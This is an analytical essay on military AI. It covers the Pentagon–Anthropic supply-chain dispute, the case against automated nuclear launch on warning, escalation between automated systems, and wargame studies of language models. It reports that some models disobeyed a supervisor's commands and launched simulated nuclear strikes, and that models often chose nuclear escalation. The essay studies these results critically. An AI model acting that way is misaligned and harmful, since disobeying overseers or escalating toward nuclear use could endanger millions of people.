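The Pentagon said it would use Anthropic's technology only in legal ways, according to the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Axios it was impractical to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. This concern is reasonable, because a commander cannot ask a company's lawyers mid-operation whether a drone counts as fully autonomous. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, went further and accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In his statement, Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies,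 makes military decisions.

A model can be too unreliable for some of the lawful uses that a contract permits, so a promise to obey the law does not resolve the argument about reliability. The department could reply that its own testers are responsible for judging whether a model is good enough, along with the senior officials who review autonomous weapons under the directive. That reply would be stronger if the testers had the time and staff that Khlaaf thinks they lack.

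On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He acted under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation, finding that it punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

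On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

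The majority's concern arises from buying a model that somebody else built. A ministry that cannot fully inspect the model has to trust the supplier about what the model will refuse to do and how often it will be wrong. But the judges were applying procurement law and did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors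 to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. These exclusions are much broader than the two limits the company says it kept, so the two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. The official who spoke to Axios in February said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing to work with the Pentagon. Their products are also general-purpose models, so the department would need the same evidence of reliability before putting one in charge of a weapon.

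## Nuclear command and escalation between automated systems

Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest candidate for a military use of AI that is unsafe in principle. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes giving that decision to a language model. Software can also help detect an attack, carry messages between leaders and their forces, and plan possible strikes. Not all the objections to an automated launch apply to these supporting tasks.

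### A machine with launch authority

If a country connected its missile-warning software directly to its missiles, an alarm would start a launch without any human decision. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no recordings of one to train or test the software on. Attacks are also so rare that almost all alarms would be false.

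A single mistake would be a catastrophe, so the country could not introduce the system gradually and learn from its errors, as an army could with the vehicle drone. For the same reason, limiting the number of attacks would not help.

The lack of recordings matters less for small events, because satellites regularly record missile tests and space launches, and engineers can use those recordings to train software to recognize a launch. But engineers can only guess what hundreds of launches would look like while an enemy was jamming radars and blinding satellites.

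The rarity of attacks is easiest to understand with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it raises a false alarm with a probability of one in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. In a million days, which is about 2,700 years, the country could expect one attack and 100 false alarms. One false alarm every 27 years may sound like an excellent record. But a machine that launched on every alarm would have about two chances in three of starting a nuclear war by mistake within 30 years.

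For 99% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 100 million days. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million days (more than 800,000 years) without a false alarm.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is a good safeguard against false alarms. If satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. About 99% of joint alarms would then be real. However, a shared fault might fool both at once. In November 1979, a training scenario on an American air-defence computer made a mass Soviet attack appear on screens in several command centres. If a shared fault happened even once in a million days, only about half of joint alarms would be real. Testers would need more than 8,000 years of operation to show that such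 faults were rarer than that.

A defender of the machine could also object that a one-in-a-million daily chance of attack is too low for a crisis. If the chance rose to one in 1,000, about 91% of the original system's alarms would be real. But false alarms may become more common in a crisis, because both sides move forces and jam each other's sensors. If they became ten times as common, only about half the alarms would be real. The right response to an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, and nobody has the data to measure that.

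### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

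Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A programmer could now write a rule that five missiles are not a first strike, but someone would have had to think of that rule before the alarm. An enemy who learned of the rule could also exploit it by aiming only five missiles at the country's leaders.

One good decision does not show that people are reliable. Petrov later said he had never been completely sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on. He also had no authority to launch anything, so his superiors might have caught the mistake themselves.

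A president who launched on every alarm would be as dangerous as a machine that did the same. The calculation is therefore an argument against launching on a warning alone, whoever makes the decision. A person is safer only if she can wait, look for other evidence and refuse. Engineers could build a machine that waited too, but they could not show that it would stop waiting at the right moment, because only real nuclear attacks could provide the evidence. Better software would not supply that evidence, so automated launch on warning is unsafe in principle.

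### Automated retaliation as a deterrent

Supporters of automation can reply that it might prevent a war. An enemy might attack first if he believed he could kill a country's leaders before they ordered a response. If a machine would retaliate anyway, he would gain nothing by killing them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose, though according to published accounts, officers in a bunker still had to carry out the launch. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that an automated system may make a nuclear threat more believable because it reduces human control.

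This is a serious argument, but reduced control makes a mistaken launch harder to stop. Over a million days, on the invented figures, a machine that launched on warning could prevent at most one attack but would respond to 100 false alarms. It also could not deter an enemy who did not know about it or did not believe in it.

A better design would launch only if it detected nuclear explosions on the country's own soil and had lost contact with the country's leaders. Instruments can measure an explosion's flash, shock wave and radiation, so false alarms should be much rarer. But the instruments might not show who was responsible. The explosion might be an accident with one of the country's own weapons, or an attack by a third country that wanted the other two to fight. And if the leaders agreed to a ceasefire after losing their links to the machine, they could not tell it to stop.

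Countries with missile submarines can get most of the deterrent benefit of automated retaliation without automating it. A submarine hidden at sea can survive a first strike, and its crew can retaliate later, when people have had time to find out who attacked. Automated retaliation would add more to deterrence for a country whose few missiles all sit in known places on land. Such a country would be the most tempted to automate, but it would also have the least time to check an alarm and so be the most likely to launch by mistake.

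### Early warning, communications and planning

The US Congress endorsed several supporting roles for AI in its defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. These include protecting early-warning and communications networks, making planning more efficient and modelling how weapons work. Congress also asked for particular care to keep AI from exposing critical strategic assets to compromise.

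Early-warning satellites constantly detect fires, rockets and reflected sunlight, so engineers can test whether software's explanations of these ordinary events are correct. They cannot test nearly as well whether the software would dismiss a disguised attack as harmless. Officers should therefore treat its explanation as a reason to check a particular sensor or cloud, and keep the original data on their screens.

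The software could do harm even with a person in charge. If it shows the officer only the verdict "attack, 97%", she may not ask which sensors disagree. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts warn that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making.

Communications are easier to make safe because engineers can separate the routing of messages from their authentication. AI could choose a route for a message when an enemy has destroyed some of the links. A conventional program, which engineers can verify, could then check the codes that prove the message came from the president. If the AI chose badly, the message might arrive late or not at all, but the AI could not create a valid order. A late order could still be disastrous, so the network would need fixed backup routes that did not rely on the AI.

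Staff who use AI to draft war plans in peacetime can spend months checking the target data and the likely civilian deaths, but they have only minutes if the president asks for a new option while missiles may be in the air. If the AI leaves out the option of waiting, it influences the decision even though the president makes it.

The boundary between nuclear and ordinary planning software may also blur. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for linking command systems across all the armed services. AI is central to interpreting the information these systems collect, and one of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Software that a ministry tested for conventional operations could therefore influence a nuclear decision without anyone having approved it for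 that purpose.

### Two systems that answer each other

Automated systems can also start an escalation far below the nuclear level. Suppose two rival countries use software to adjust the readiness of their forces. When country B sends up aircraft, A's software responds with 20% more than B sent. When A sends up aircraft, B's software responds with 80% as many. A's response factor is a = 1.2 and B's is b = 0.8. After n full exchanges, the size of the response is

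(ab)^n times the original size

The product ab is 0.96, so each exchange is 4% smaller than the last and the alarm fades. A's engineers simulate this and conclude that their software is stable. B then updates its software to respond with 90% as many aircraft as A. The product rises to 1.08, and after 30 exchanges the response is ten times its original size. If each exchange takes a minute, this takes half an hour, even though A has not changed its software and both systems work as designed.

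A's engineers could not have foreseen this because B keeps its rules secret. B has good reason to do so, since an enemy who knew the rules could provoke a response on purpose or stay just below the level that triggers one. Even after A's officers notice the escalation, they cannot tell whether B's software is reacting to theirs or B's government has decided to attack, because both would look the same on radar.

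Engineers can still reduce the danger by changing only one side's system. If A lowered its factor to 1, the product would fall to 0.9 and the escalation would fade again. A could also require an officer's approval beyond a certain level of readiness, which would break the loop whatever B's software did. A's commanders might refuse, because they would then be less prepared for a real attack. They would have to weigh that disadvantage against the danger of starting a war that neither government wanted.

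### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010 a large American investor used a program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts, agreements tied to the later value of a share index. The program set its selling rate according to trading volume and ignored the price. In the regulators' account, fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster.

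Share indexes that were already down fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered most of the fall, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

The crash shows how ordinary programs can produce a result that none of their owners intended. But all the trades went through exchanges, which could pause trading for everyone. Rival armies have no shared institution that can pause both sides' systems. A hotline lets leaders talk, but it cannot stop the other side's software, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

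In other respects, the comparison with trading programs exaggerates the military danger. Trading programs act many times a second and can profit from each trade, whereas aircraft take minutes to move and governments usually have strong reasons to avoid a war. Most military software also still cannot use force without an officer's involvement. The comparison becomes more accurate as armies remove those officers to gain speed.

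### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have let language models play national leaders to see whether they escalate. The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model acted for a country and could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. As Fujimoto and Benz report, all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare, though most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions.

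Those models are now very old. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 later models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Payne's simulations are more detailed. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a series of games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

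The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side that took the action was told that the escalation was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 95% of the games. Payne's results for each model were as follows:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with threats of strategic strikes or worse | Games with full-scale nuclear war |
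|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column can mislead because Gemini chose full-scale war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to full-scale war. In one game it had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Some of Payne's footnotes call these two cases choices, but his main text makes clear that they were accidents.

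GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. A ministry that had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was. Payne suspects that training made the model cautious by default and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this caution, but he could not check how it was trained because he was outside OpenAI.

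The outcome also depended on which models were paired. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 against Claude reached tactical nuclear use, and Claude against Gemini reached threats of strategic strikes. Payne ran each pairing only once in this scenario, so chance may explain some of the difference, but testing GPT-5.2 against itself would have given little warning of how far the game against Claude would escalate.

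No model chose even a small concession, though models sometimes reduced their level of violence. Threats did not reliably stop opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

These results are good evidence that models can recommend nuclear use in a game, but much weaker evidence about how they would advise a real government. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so models may have used nuclear weapons simply because the rules rewarded escalation. The tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer versions of the models may behave differently. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the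 rest of the scenario.

Later researchers have begun to vary the conditions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and examines whether another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing from escalation to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Repeating Payne's games with human players and a heavy penalty for civilian deaths would help show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

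### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain promise more broadly to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Under the American and Chinese wording, software could produce a warning of an attack on its own as long as a president decided how to respond. The French and British wording would require human control and involvement in producing the warning if it was critical to the decision.

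In the same resolution, 80/23, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including those with AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution passed with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

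A government may accept human control over nuclear launch and still vote against the resolution because it does not want the General Assembly to supervise its nuclear forces. France and Britain voted against it despite their own promise of human control. Even so, the resolution is not binding, and the states it concerns most did not support it.

American law is also weaker than it may appear. In the 2025 act, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This policy covers the stage between the president's order and the launch, but it does not limit how much of the advice behind the order may come from AI.

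In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would go further by forbidding the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reported. The draft does not include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence act in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

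None of these promises includes a way for other countries to check it. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with an earlier missile treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Inspectors have no similar instrument for software. Even if a country let them read its code, it could install a different version after they left.

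A physical barrier would be easier to inspect. If a missile could launch only after two people turned keys, and no electronic signal could replace the keys, an inspector could in theory examine the wiring. But few governments would show a rival how their launch systems work, because the rival might find a way to disable them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, so the two countries would have to rebuild an inspection system before extending it to software.

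For now, other countries have to rely mainly on leaders' self-interest in not letting a machine make their most important decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons. That motive is weaker in a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first, and such a government also has the most to gain from automated retaliation.
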